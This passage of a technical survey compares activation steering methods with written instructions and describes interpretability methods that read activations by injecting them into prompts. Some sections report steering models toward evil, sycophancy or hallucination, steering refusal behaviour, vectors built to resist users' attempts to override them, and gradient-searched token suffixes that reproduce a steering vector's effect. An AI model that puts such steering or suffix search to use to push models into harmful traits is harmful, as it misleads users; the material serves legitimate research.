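where y is an answer that follows the instruction. T is a temperature of 10, by which the method divides all scores before the softmax. Two tokens whose scores differ by 5 normally have odds of 148 to 1, but at this temperature the odds are 1.6 to 1. The student therefore has to match the teacher's probabilities for unlikely tokens too, and not only its first choice. Each instruction has ten wordings, so that the vector doesn't depend on one of them.

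Single vectors worked as well as these short instructions. In Qwen3-8B, the answers met the requirement 92.0% of the time with a vector and 91.7% with the written instruction. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 91.1% and 90.4%.

### Combining behaviours

Placing two of these vectors side by side works less well, because training never exposed the model to both at once. Radevski and colleagues therefore train one more vector, e_and, to go between them. The student's input becomes

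[x, e₁, e_and, e₂]

and the teacher receives both written instructions. The behaviour vectors stay frozen at this stage, so only e_and can change. To keep it from turning into a copy of some behaviour, the loss includes a penalty of

0.5 · Σ_b cos²(e_and, e_b)

where b runs over the behaviours used in this stage. The penalty is zero when e_and is at right angles to all of them.

Training e_and used pairs drawn from 11 behaviours. The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) had their own vectors but were left out of this training. A combination counts as unseen if it includes at least one of these four. Combinations of three behaviours were new even without one of the four, since training used only pairs.

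The next table gives the share of answers from Qwen3-8B that met every requirement, averaged over all orders of the behaviours.

| Method | Two, seen | Two, unseen | Three, seen | Three, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors added to activations | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| LM-Steer | 18.1% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
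| Behaviour vectors side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Joined by the trained e_and | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Trained vectors and written instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

The trained vectors' large leads over the first two methods mean little. LM-Steer, which applies a linear transformation to the model's output word embeddings, suits soft preferences such as a positive tone, and earlier work had found that steering vectors alone do poorly on checkable requirements. The merged adapters are a better comparison because Radevski and colleagues trained one for each behaviour with the same distillation objective as the vectors. The vectors beat the merged adapters by 32 points on unseen combinations of two behaviours and by 42 points on unseen combinations of three.

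Written instructions are the strongest alternative to the vectors. They matched the vectors on seen combinations but scored 5.1 and 5.5 points lower on unseen ones. Both methods did worse on unseen combinations. The distinction doesn't apply to written instructions, which involve no training, so much of the drop must come from harder requirements. For instance, title case in German conflicts with the language's rules for capital letters.

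The trained e_and clearly improves on placing the behaviour vectors side by side, but how it works is less certain. The behaviour vectors lie near related words, with the one for French closest to "French", whereas e_and isn't close to anything in the vocabulary. It might encode a general rule for combining requirements, as Radevski and colleagues argue, or it might just make the model follow nearby behaviour vectors more strictly. Placing e_and next to a single behaviour vector would help distinguish these explanations.

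### How far the advantage extends

The lead over written instructions appears mainly in the Qwen models. The table shows results for unseen combinations of three behaviours.

| Model | Written instructions | Trained vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion weights | 33.8% | 33.9% | 43.4% |
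| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 40.2% | 39.5% | 52.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.5% | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 30.9% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.1% | 18.8% | 26.7% |

In the five models outside the Qwen family, vectors and written instructions perform about equally on average, possibly because a larger Qwen model wrote the training answers, making them closer to what Qwen models would write themselves. Using both together beat written instructions alone in every model, by up to 12.7 points, but the prompt is no longer shorter.

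Even the Qwen results are less certain than their printed margins of 0.1 to 0.2 points suggest. When Radevski and colleagues varied the weight of the right-angle penalty in Qwen3-4B, accuracy on unseen triples was 59.8% with no penalty, 53.4% at 0.25, 60.7% at 0.5 and 51.3% at 1. They conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to this setting, but accuracy varied by more than the method's lead over written instructions and followed no pattern, so repeated training runs might differ by several points.

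The order of the vectors matters too. For three behaviours in Qwen3-8B, the best and worst orders differed by an average of 25.5 points with trained vectors and 18.1 with written instructions. Radevski and colleagues then added a fourth requirement in Qwen3-14B, that the answer be in JSON. The trained vectors fell to 53.5%, below the 64.4% for written instructions, and the gap between their best and worst orders grew to 60 points, compared with 19.5 for written instructions. Four behaviours can be ordered in 24 ways, so anyone relying on the vectors alone would have to test many orders to find one that works.

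## Steering at one position or at every position

Radevski and colleagues needed a training run for every vector. The simplest steering vectors need no training because they are computed directly from a model's activations. Researchers then choose whether to add the vector at one token, throughout the prompt, or at every token the model reads and produces.

### A difference of two averages

The usual method, difference in means, starts with one set of texts that shows a behaviour, such as politeness, and another that doesn't. The researcher runs every text through the frozen model and records the activation at one layer and one position, often the last. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the two sets, the steering direction is

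r = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

Anything the two sets share on average cancels out. Dividing by the length of the difference gives r a length of 1, so the strength c alone determines the size of the change when the researcher adds the vector to an activation h:

h ← h + c·r

Suppose a model has a width of two, and its activations average (30, 40) on polite texts and (30, 35) on rude ones. The difference is (0, 5), so r is (0, 1). A typical polite activation is 50 units long, so adding r at a strength of 5 moves it by a tenth of its length.

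Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, built each of their vectors for safety, sentiment and politeness this way, from 100 positive and 100 negative texts. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation, at nine layers spread through the model. They then used 50 tuning examples to pick the strength and layer that produced the behaviour most often while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal score on a test of ability.

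Even a well-chosen vector works on some inputs and fails on others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute this to overlap between concepts. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of them must overlap, and steering toward one also changes others. Each input has an ideal steering direction, from its current activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. An averaged vector deviates from this direction, and the deviation can help or hinder depending on the mix of concepts in that input. They argue that the size of the deviation is predictable but its effect is not. If they are right, improving the averaged vector can't eliminate all of the failures.

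### Where to add the vector

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes two early methods that add vectors at different positions. Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of two prompts and adds it at one position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every position during generation. The next table gives the number of additions that each common choice of positions requires for a 20-token prompt and a 200-token answer.

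| Positions steered | Additions |
|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 1 |
| All prompt tokens | 20 |
| All output tokens | 200 |
| All tokens | 220 |

All four choices insert the same vector, but they affect very different amounts of the model's computation. Steering every output token pushes the model towards politeness even while it is multiplying two numbers or copying a name. The last prompt token matters because the model predicts the first token of its answer there. In a chat model, this token usually belongs to the template that separates the user's message from the answer.

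### When changing a token equals adding one

Zhu and Zhu study a method they call Prefix Steering, which adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token and sometimes the first few output tokens. The idea comes from written instructions, which enter once, at the start, and influence later tokens through attention. Zhu and Zhu therefore ask when changing an existing token can have the same effect on attention as adding a new token to the prompt.

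Take one attention head at a later position with query q. Before the softmax divides by the total, a position with key kⱼ and value vⱼ has the weight aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √dₖ), so the head's output is Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ. Let t be the last token of the existing prompt and p a token that someone could add after it. Adding p contributes one more term to each sum. Steering leaves p out and changes t's activation from h_t to h_t + r, which changes both t's key and its value. (Here r can have any length.) The two outputs are equal if the changed token has

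weight a_t + a_p

value (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

For example, let t have weight 3 and value (4, 0), and let p have weight 1 and value (0, 4). Together they contribute 3·(4, 0) + 1·(0, 4) = (12, 4) to the upper sum and 3 + 1 = 4 to the lower sum. A single token with weight 4 and value (3, 1) contributes the same to both sums.

One vector r has to produce both changes, and the proof builds it in two steps:

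1. Move h_t towards h_p by the fraction a_p / (a_t + a_p), which is a quarter of the way in the example. Values are a linear function of activations, so this gives the right value.
2. Add a multiple of another direction, z, that changes the key but not the value, until the weight is right. In total, t's attention score has to rise by ln((a_t + a_p) / a_t), which is ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 in the example.

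The theorem requires a direction z with W_V z = 0 and q·(W_K z) ≠ 0, where W_V and W_K are the matrices that compute values and keys. This condition is usually easy to meet. In a model of width 4,096, a head with 128-dimensional values has a W_V that maps at least 3,968 dimensions to zero, and only one direction among these needs to change the query's attention score. Steering a token in this way also changes its share of attention relative to the other text tokens, which a prefix cannot do within a layer.

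The theorem also assumes that the query and all the other activations are the same whether p joins the prompt or r changes t. In a complete model, the two interventions change the activations of later tokens differently at each layer, so the queries come to differ. The proof leaves out normalisation and information about word order, and it covers only one head. A real layer has many heads that all take the same steered activation as input. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head case in which a suitable r exists for each head separately, but no single r works for both.

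The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a steering vector can replace an instruction in a whole model. It also doesn't describe the vectors used in the experiments, which come from difference in means. According to the paper's main text, these vectors are "highly correlated" with the directions the proof's method produces, but the appendix reports only positive cosine similarities and partial alignment in one model.

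### Why more tokens make the match harder to keep

The steered token t stays in the context as the answer grows, and every new token attends to it with a new query, q′. The same r still gives an exact match if the change in the query, q′ − q, is perpendicular to two vectors. One is k_p − k_t, the difference between the keys of the added and existing tokens, which determines their relative weights. The other is W_K r, which determines how much steering multiplies the weight of t. In a head with 128-dimensional queries, the query can therefore change freely in at least 126 dimensions. If it also changes in the remaining dimensions, the error grows at most in proportion to the size of that part of the change.

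Repeating a vector at more positions doesn't make it a more reliable substitute for a prompt, because each further prompt token or steered token can add another key whose relative weight has to stay the same. With m added prompt tokens and k steered ones, only 128 − m − k free dimensions are guaranteed. That leaves at least 107 if steering at one position has to match a 20-token instruction, but possibly none if steering at 127 positions has to match a single added token.

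Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, which includes the normalisation and position information that the proof omits. The number of free dimensions fell as they added prompt tokens or steered more tokens. The mismatch between the attention outputs grew with the distance from the free dimensions and tended to be larger with more tokens.

### Trading duration for strength

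A single steered position can partly make up for its shorter duration with greater strength. To find out how much it needs, suppose for a moment that steering doesn't change the attention weights. Adding λr at every position in a set S changes the head's output by

λ · (Σ aᵢ over S / Σ aᵢ over all positions) · W_V r

because each steered value contributes in proportion to its share of attention. Adding βr only at position j changes the output by

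β · (aⱼ / Σ aᵢ over all positions) · W_V r

Setting the two equal cancels the common factors and gives the matching strength:

β* = λ · (Σ aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

Suppose four steered positions have weights 1, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 8, and the strength at each is λ = 0.1. To match their combined effect, steering only the last position takes a strength of 0.1 · 8 / 4 = 0.2, while steering only the first takes 0.1 · 8 / 1 = 0.8. The number of positions matters less than the attention they receive. If 128 positions had equal weights, steering only one of them would take a strength of 0.1 · 128 = 12.8.

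The match is only approximate because r changes keys as well as values. Suppose the four positions are the whole context and each unit of r raises a position's attention score by 1. Adding r at strength 0.2 to the last position then multiplies its unnormalized attention weight by e^0.2, from 4 to about 4.89. Its share of attention grows from 50% to 55%, so the vector contributes about 10% more than intended. The error bound is proportional to the change in score per unit of r, so the match is exact if r doesn't change the scores.

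In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering over 128 positions at λ = 0.1 with steering at a single position at a range of strengths. The predicted strength, β*, gave the smallest average difference in attention output. But this isn't enough to choose a strength, because every later token has its own query and therefore its own β*. A perfect match would also reproduce any harm the longer intervention does to the model's abilities, and avoiding that harm is the main reason to shorten it.

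### One or five positions against all of them

Zhu and Zhu ran the behavioural experiments on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion weights and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. They steered one position, five positions, or every position from the last prompt token to the end of the answer, which they call full steering. They also tested a written instruction and the unsteered model. Besides adding a vector, they tried COAST, which rotates each activation to a chosen angle from r without changing its length.

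Three of the five tasks called for a general manner of answering: refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, or being polite. For these tasks, the researchers measured ability separately on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. In the other two, the model solved mathematics problems and had to give its final answer on the last line, in a box for one task and as plain text for the other. Here they measured ability by the share of correct answers. The vector for each format came from the same problems with and without the written format instruction.

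Steering at only one or five positions often kept much of the effect on behaviour of steering at every position, and it reduced the model's ability less. In some cases, steering at every position produced the behaviour more often. In OLMo 3 7B, steering at one position generally preserved more ability than steering at five, but steering at five gave stronger control. In that model, Zhu and Zhu also tried reducing the steering strength gradually or adjusting it at each token. Several of these schedules gave stronger control than steering at only a few positions, but none consistently improved both control and ability.

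Written instructions did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to box them fits that tendency, while an instruction not to has to override it.

The comparison may understate how well full steering works. Each tested strength is ten times the last, and the best strength for steering hundreds of positions could easily fall between two of them. Testing more closely spaced strengths would show whether it does.

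### What each choice costs in ability

Zhu and Zhu plot their scores but don't list them. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a similar comparison, using vectors trained specifically for a few prompt tokens. Each vector makes a model bring one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers.

Bao and colleagues train the direction v and its strength α together, so nobody has to search for a suitable strength afterwards. Only the product αv affects the model, and its components should neither vanish nor explode as the width n grows. They therefore start the components of v at a size of about 1/√n and α at about √n, which is 1/64 and 64 for a width of 4,096, apart from constants that they tune once. They scale the learning rates in the same way. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, full-sequence vectors scored 0.736 out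 of 2 when the strength was trained too, compared with 0.072 when it was fixed at 1.

The next table compares steering positions on ten concepts per model. The first number in each cell is an overall score from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The second measures only the presence of the concept. Each number is the best result from a range of settings, so the two numbers in a cell may come from different settings.

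| Positions steered | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First two prompt tokens | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Last two prompt tokens | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.94 | 1.11 / 1.28 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
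| First four and last four | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |

Steering the whole prompt brought the concept into the answer most strongly but made the rest of the answer worse. Steering four positions gave the best overall score in all three models, and steering eight did slightly worse. The prompts were 13 to 21 tokens long on average, so four positions covered a substantial part of them.

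The larger AxBench test used 500 concepts for each of the two Gemma models and 100 for Qwen. The best vectors added only at prompt tokens scored 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102 on the three models, in that order. Vectors trained the same way but added at every token scored lower on all three, at 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982. A written instruction scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060, clearly beating both kinds of vector on the second Gemma model.

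Differences in ability were much larger. Bao and colleagues steered the models towards a concept while the models solved school mathematics problems, in prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the overall steering score.

| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
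| Written instruction | 61.0% / 1.03 | 88.6% / 1.33 | 93.4% / 1.47 |
| Vector at all tokens | 5.6% / 0.70 | 4.2% / 0.75 | 6.9% / 0.90 |
| Vector at a few prompt tokens | 50.3% / 0.39 | 66.8% / 0.58 | 79.2% / 1.08 |

Steering every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. Steering only a few prompt tokens preserved most of it, but the written instruction did better on both measures in every model. In the two Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors also lost much of their effect on behaviour in these long prompts, possibly because attention was divided between the steered positions and about a thousand others.

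When the user's message told the model to avoid the concept, full-strength vectors at every token were the hardest to override, and the written instruction was the easiest. Vectors applied only to the prompt were easier to override than those at every token, but they preserved more of the model's ability. Full-strength vectors at every token may still be the right choice for someone who expects users to work against the steering, even though they reduce ability more.

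Bao and colleagues argue that a vector made for every position, including a difference in means, can't be applied unchanged at only a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two uses differ. Zhu and Zhu later showed that this can work without retraining, at least for refusal, tone and answer format. Those behaviours may be easier to steer because training includes many examples of refusing and few of mentioning a bridge in every answer.

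### Imitating a prompt token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a written instruction does to activations during the answer. They had a model write an answer with the instruction in its prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference at each token i is the instruction's effect there:

Δᵢ = Aᵢ(with instruction) − Aᵢ(without)

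Constant steering is a good imitation only if Δᵢ is about equally large at every token. When Llama 3.2 3B was instructed to flatter the user, Δᵢ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same pattern for other behaviours and models.

They therefore calculate a separate strength for each token from the activation already there:

Aᵢ ← Aᵢ + α · max(0, w·Aᵢ + b) · z

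Training finds the steering direction z, the vector w and the number b, while α sets the overall strength. The method adds 3αz at a token where w·Aᵢ + b is 3, and nothing where it is −1. The training target is usually the activations that the written instruction produced. One version steers a single layer, and another steers all of them, with separate trained parameters for each layer.

The next table gives scores out of 100 for how strongly the answers showed a requested trait, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each method's strength was set so that its answers were as coherent as those from a written instruction. The vectors in every row except the first were trained on the instruction's activations.

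| Method | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

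Heyman and Vandeputte found that setting the steering strength separately for each token, rather than keeping it constant, added 9 to 25 points when they injected the vector at one layer. It made little difference when they injected vectors at all layers. They suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant strength to the relevant tokens. They also found no substantial difference between steering both the question and the answer and steering only the answer.

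AxBench allows a rough comparison with the prompt-only vectors, because both papers used layer 20 of the same 9-billion-weight Gemma model. One trained vector scored 0.905 when added at a few prompt tokens. One added at every token scored 0.903 with constant strength and 0.900 with token-specific strengths. Using all layers raised the every-token scores to 1.053 with constant strength and 1.120 with token-specific strengths, compared with 1.075 for a written instruction. Adding layers helped far more than adding positions, as Li and Liang had found with trained prefixes.

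Written instructions still beat steering on some formatting requirements. In a test of 12 types of requirement, instructions succeeded 85.7% of the time in the larger Gemma model and 72.5% in Phi-3-mini, compared with 71.9% and 69.0% for the best steering method. Steering did better in the other two models. Some requirements include a variable detail, such as the number of sections, and a fixed vector for "multiple sections" cannot specify that number. Combining the instruction with token-specific steering at one layer raised success to between 83.2% and 93.1% in all four models, with a small to moderate loss of coherence.

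Like an instruction, a single steered token affects tokens throughout the answer, and it affects each one by a different amount, depending on how much that token attends to it. Prefix Steering could therefore resemble a written instruction more closely than constant steering does, even though both use the same vector. Nobody has yet compared Prefix Steering's effect on later activations with Δᵢ.

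### How a brief push can last

In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering only the last prompt token made OLMo 3 7B begin its answer with "Sorry", and the refusal continued without further steering. This kind of persistence is the easiest to explain, because an unsteered model would probably also refuse if its answer began with "Sorry".

The formatting tasks are harder to explain in this way, because the required format appears only in the last line, and the model's reasoning before that may contain no hint of it. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the brief intervention may change some internal state that continues to guide the answer, or that the generated text may carry the effect forward. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

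The first explanation is plausible even without a separate memory, because the steered token's keys and values in the later layers stay available and the model can still attend to them when it reaches the last line. Attention knockout, which Tarasov and colleagues used to locate the damage from memory vectors, could test this. A researcher would let the steered model write its first few lines, then block all further attention to the steered position. If the answer still ended in the requested format, either the text already written or the activations of other tokens must have carried the effect. Running the same lines through an unsteered model would distinguish between the two.

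### From a steering vector to an input and back

Using a steering vector requires access to a model's activations, which someone who can only send it text doesn't have. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar searched for text with the same effect as a steering vector that makes a model answer English prompts in German. The vector was computed by difference in means.

For each prompt, the search looks for a suffix of 20 tokens. It uses gradients to pick promising replacements, tries them one token at a time, and keeps the one that minimises

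Σ ‖activation with the suffix − activation with the steering vector‖²

The sum runs over four layers and the template tokens between the user's message and the answer. Adding the steering vector directly at these tokens produced German answers to 90.0% of 30 prompts in the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. The suffixes reached 86.7%. A similar search that optimised for a fixed German opening sentence, without any steering vector, reached 36.7%.

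Akar also replaced the suffix with 20 learned vectors, making it a soft prompt trained to imitate a steering vector. When the target steering vector was at half strength, restricting the suffix to real tokens made it much less effective. The learned vectors produced German answers to 96.7% of prompts, compared with 53.3% for real tokens. At full strength, the difference was smaller, with 93.3% for learned vectors and 86.7% for real tokens.

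Finally, Akar turned the suffixes back into steering vectors by subtracting the activations without a suffix from those with one, again at the template tokens. Akar then added the difference to the model's activations in place of the suffix.

| Vector recovered from suffixes | Normal strength | Double strength |
|---|---|---|
| From each prompt's own suffix | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Average over all 30 prompts | 66.7% | 80.0% |

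The average worked better than the vectors made for the individual prompts, probably because averaging removes what is specific to one prompt or suffix. With 30 prompts, the 10-point gap between the best recovered vector and the original steering vector is a difference of three answers. The suffixes had been optimised to imitate a steering vector, so the experiment doesn't show that every useful prompt can be converted into one.

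At normal strength, the vectors from individual suffixes did worse than the suffixes themselves (50.0% against 86.7%), probably because the recovered vector keeps only the suffix's effect on the template tokens. When the suffix is in the prompt, every token of the answer can also attend to it directly.

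## Reading one activation by placing it in a prompt

Injection can also turn activations into words. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text of interest and copy the activation h at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder token, such as "x", and invites the model to repeat, complete or describe whatever stands there.
3. Run the model on the second prompt up to a chosen layer, and replace the placeholder's activation with f(h). The function f can leave h unchanged, rescale it, or transform it in some other way.
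4. Continue from that layer and let the model write.

The second prompt contains none of the original text, so anything in the answer that is specific to that text must have come through the vector. The rest comes from the prompt and what the model already knows. The main difficulty is telling which parts of the answer came from the vector.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Two papers introduced the method in early 2024. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) present it in *Patchscopes* as a general framework. The researcher can choose the layers, the prompt and the function f, and can even use a different model for the second run. In one experiment, their second prompt listed three names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's activation with the activation of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from successive layers of Vicuna,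 a chat model with 13 billion weights. Given activations from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 4 it described a title held by queens, from layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and from layer 6 Diana herself. Attention had apparently brought in the earlier words of the name over several layers.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran a larger test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to extract facts about the subject of a sentence. The prompt could be "The largest city in x", with the activation for "United States" replacing x. They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Injection needed no training and did significantly better than the probe on six of twelve kinds of fact and worse on one. For company CEOs, it was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for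 the probe.

The comparison favours injection. An injection answer counted as correct if it appeared in the 20 generated tokens for any choice of target layer, while the probe produced only one answer. The probe could also choose only among answers in its training examples, so it could not name a CEO who wasn't in them. The result also doesn't show that the activation contained the CEO's name. The test used only facts that GPT-J could complete when asked in words, so an activation that identified only the company would have been enough for the second run to supply the CEO. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the injection can add information.

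In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) worked mainly with a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights. They put the same activation on five placeholder tokens at layer 3 and began the model's answer with a promise to summarise the message. Repeating the vector adds no information but probably increases the attention it receives. In their main test, the model had read a description of a game world, and they used the injected activation to determine which of two states an object was in. Accuracy was 60% to 80%, depending on the source layer, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well.

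SelfIE also includes a check on how much the vector contributed to each word. If tᵢ is a word in the description, its relevancy score is

P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, h) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If injecting the activation raises the probability of "Everest" after "Mount" from 0.30 to 0.95, the word scores 0.65. If "attraction" goes from 0.80 to 0.82, it scores 0.02, and the model probably wrote it because it usually follows "popular tourist". (The numbers are invented.) A high score shows that the activation made the word more likely, but the word can still be false, and a true word can score low if it was easy to guess without the activation.

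### Layer, strength and wording

SelfIE generally worked best when the activation was injected before layer 20 of the model's 80, probably because injecting it later leaves too few layers to carry the information to the last token. In Patchscopes, where the source and target layers were the same, descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the placeholder causes this decline, because its original activations remain in the layers below the injection and the words of the description can still attend to them.

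The prompt can fail even when the vector is readable. When Chen, Vondrick and Mao asked the model to choose between two states, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave some other answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the largest model. When the smaller models did choose one of the two states, they were about as accurate as the largest.

The model's answer also depends on the strength of the injection. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) injected the vector for a sparse-autoencoder feature into a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The feature responds to code for handling events such as mouse clicks. The model described a small hill at a strength of 1, an alarm at 2 and a formal meeting at 3. All three answers were wrong but fluent, so a reader could not have detected the errors from their fluency.

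### Why a middle-layer activation can be hard to read at the input

The early layers learned to process word embeddings and their own small additions to them. An activation from a middle layer has a different typical length, and its components encode information that later layers normally use. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest that the main change happens just after the input, because input vectors have little directional similarity to later activations, which resemble one another more. In their training runs on a Qwen model, replacing a word embedding with an activation always worked worse than adding the activation after the second layer. However, they ran no controlled comparison, and the two methods differ in more than the layer.

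One remedy is to scale the vector up so much that the early layers barely change its direction before it reaches layers that can read it.

Another is to learn a projection. If h is a text's activation in one place and h′ is the same text's activation in another, a researcher can run many texts and choose a matrix A and a vector b that minimise

Σ ‖Ah + b − h′‖²

The two places can be different layers or even different models. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such projections to move activations from the 7-billion-weight Vicuna into the 13-billion-weight version, and the larger model generally described them better than the smaller one did. The projection maps vectors in one place to the corresponding vectors in the other, and training it requires no examples of good descriptions.

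### An adapter with 4,097 numbers

Pepper and colleagues train the projection on descriptions directly and keep the language model frozen. Their smallest useful adapter is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a vector. It has d + 1 trainable numbers, or 4,097 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The adapted activation replaces a placeholder's word embedding in a prompt that asks what it means. Training adjusts α and b to raise the probability of a known description. Since b is the same for every activation, it works like a soft prompt of one vector, with the scaled activation added on top.

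The training pairs came from two sources. Pepper and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, took the activation at layer 19 for each, and subtracted the average over topics. They also used feature directions from sparse autoencoders, each labeled by another model.

The next table shows adapters trained only on topics. A topic counts as identified if a separate text-comparison model scores the description as closer to it than to any other topic. For features, the language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the hit rate is the share of those texts that activate the feature.

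| Adapter | Trained numbers | Topics identified | Hit rate, Goodfire features | Hit rate, Llama Scope features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.3% | 36.4% | 30.1% |
| αh + b | 4,097 | 79.4% | 47.0% | 39.3% |
| Wh + b, with a full matrix W | 16.8 million | 93.7% | 32.0% | 22.1% |

Each method had six attempts per vector, at different strengths. The 94% score belongs to the full matrix, although the paper's abstract mentions it in the same sentence as the 4,097-number adapter. The full matrix was the best at identifying topics, but it did worse than no adapter on features, which it was not trained on. The small adapter improved all three scores. Transfer from features to topics was much weaker, and small adapters trained on features identified fewer than 9% of topics.

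Multiplying a vector by α doesn't change its direction, so the small adapter's success suggests that many directions already have similar meanings at layer 19 and at the input, and that the adapter mostly helps the model treat the vector as something to describe. A full matrix can learn a separate mapping for each direction, which fits the training vectors better but can fail on other kinds of vectors.

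Pepper and colleagues attribute about 85% of the best adapter's improvement in loss to b. This figure doesn't measure how much b contributes to reading the activation, because cross-entropy also rewards matching the labels' style, which b learns. When the training labels were in capitals, the descriptions were too, and injecting b with no activation produced a generic description. Because b is constant, the information that identifies the topic has to come from h. Little information is needed, at most 15.6 bits to pick one of 49,637 topics.

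The hit rate is a stricter test than plausibility, because a fluent but wrong description rarely produces texts that activate the feature. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, a small adapter trained on features had a hit rate of 66.8%, compared with 48.1% without an adapter and 50.0% for the original labels. Averaging over thousands of noisy labels could explain how the adapter outperformed the labels it learned from. A description can have a high hit rate and still be incomplete. If a feature responds to all programming errors, the description "division by zero" might score 100% while leaving out most of the errors that activate the feature.

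### The answer in the middle of a question

Pepper and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions could reveal a name the model hadn't written. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model may first have to identify Plato, who appears in neither the question nor the answer. They chose 500 such questions that Llama answered correctly at once, and generated ten descriptions of the activation at every layer and position. With an adapter trained on topics, the missing name appeared in at least one description for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% without an adapter.

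Requiring only one success among so many descriptions is a lenient test. On the questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. Random guessing is still unlikely to explain these successes, because the name almost never appeared before the word that made it possible to infer, such as "Republic".

A more serious alternative is that the model made the inference during the second run. All 500 questions involved names that Llama could supply when asked directly. If the activation contained only "The Republic", the model could have worked out "Plato" while describing it. A set of linear probes, which can compute much less than the model, found the name for 85.6% of the questions. This makes it more likely that the activations contained the name, though a probe can also learn to associate books with their authors. To test whether the model used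 the supposed "Plato" direction, one could block or alter it in the original run and check whether the answer changes from Athens.

### Natural language autoencoders

An adapter needs vectors with known descriptions, which are hard to get for ordinary activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. The work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

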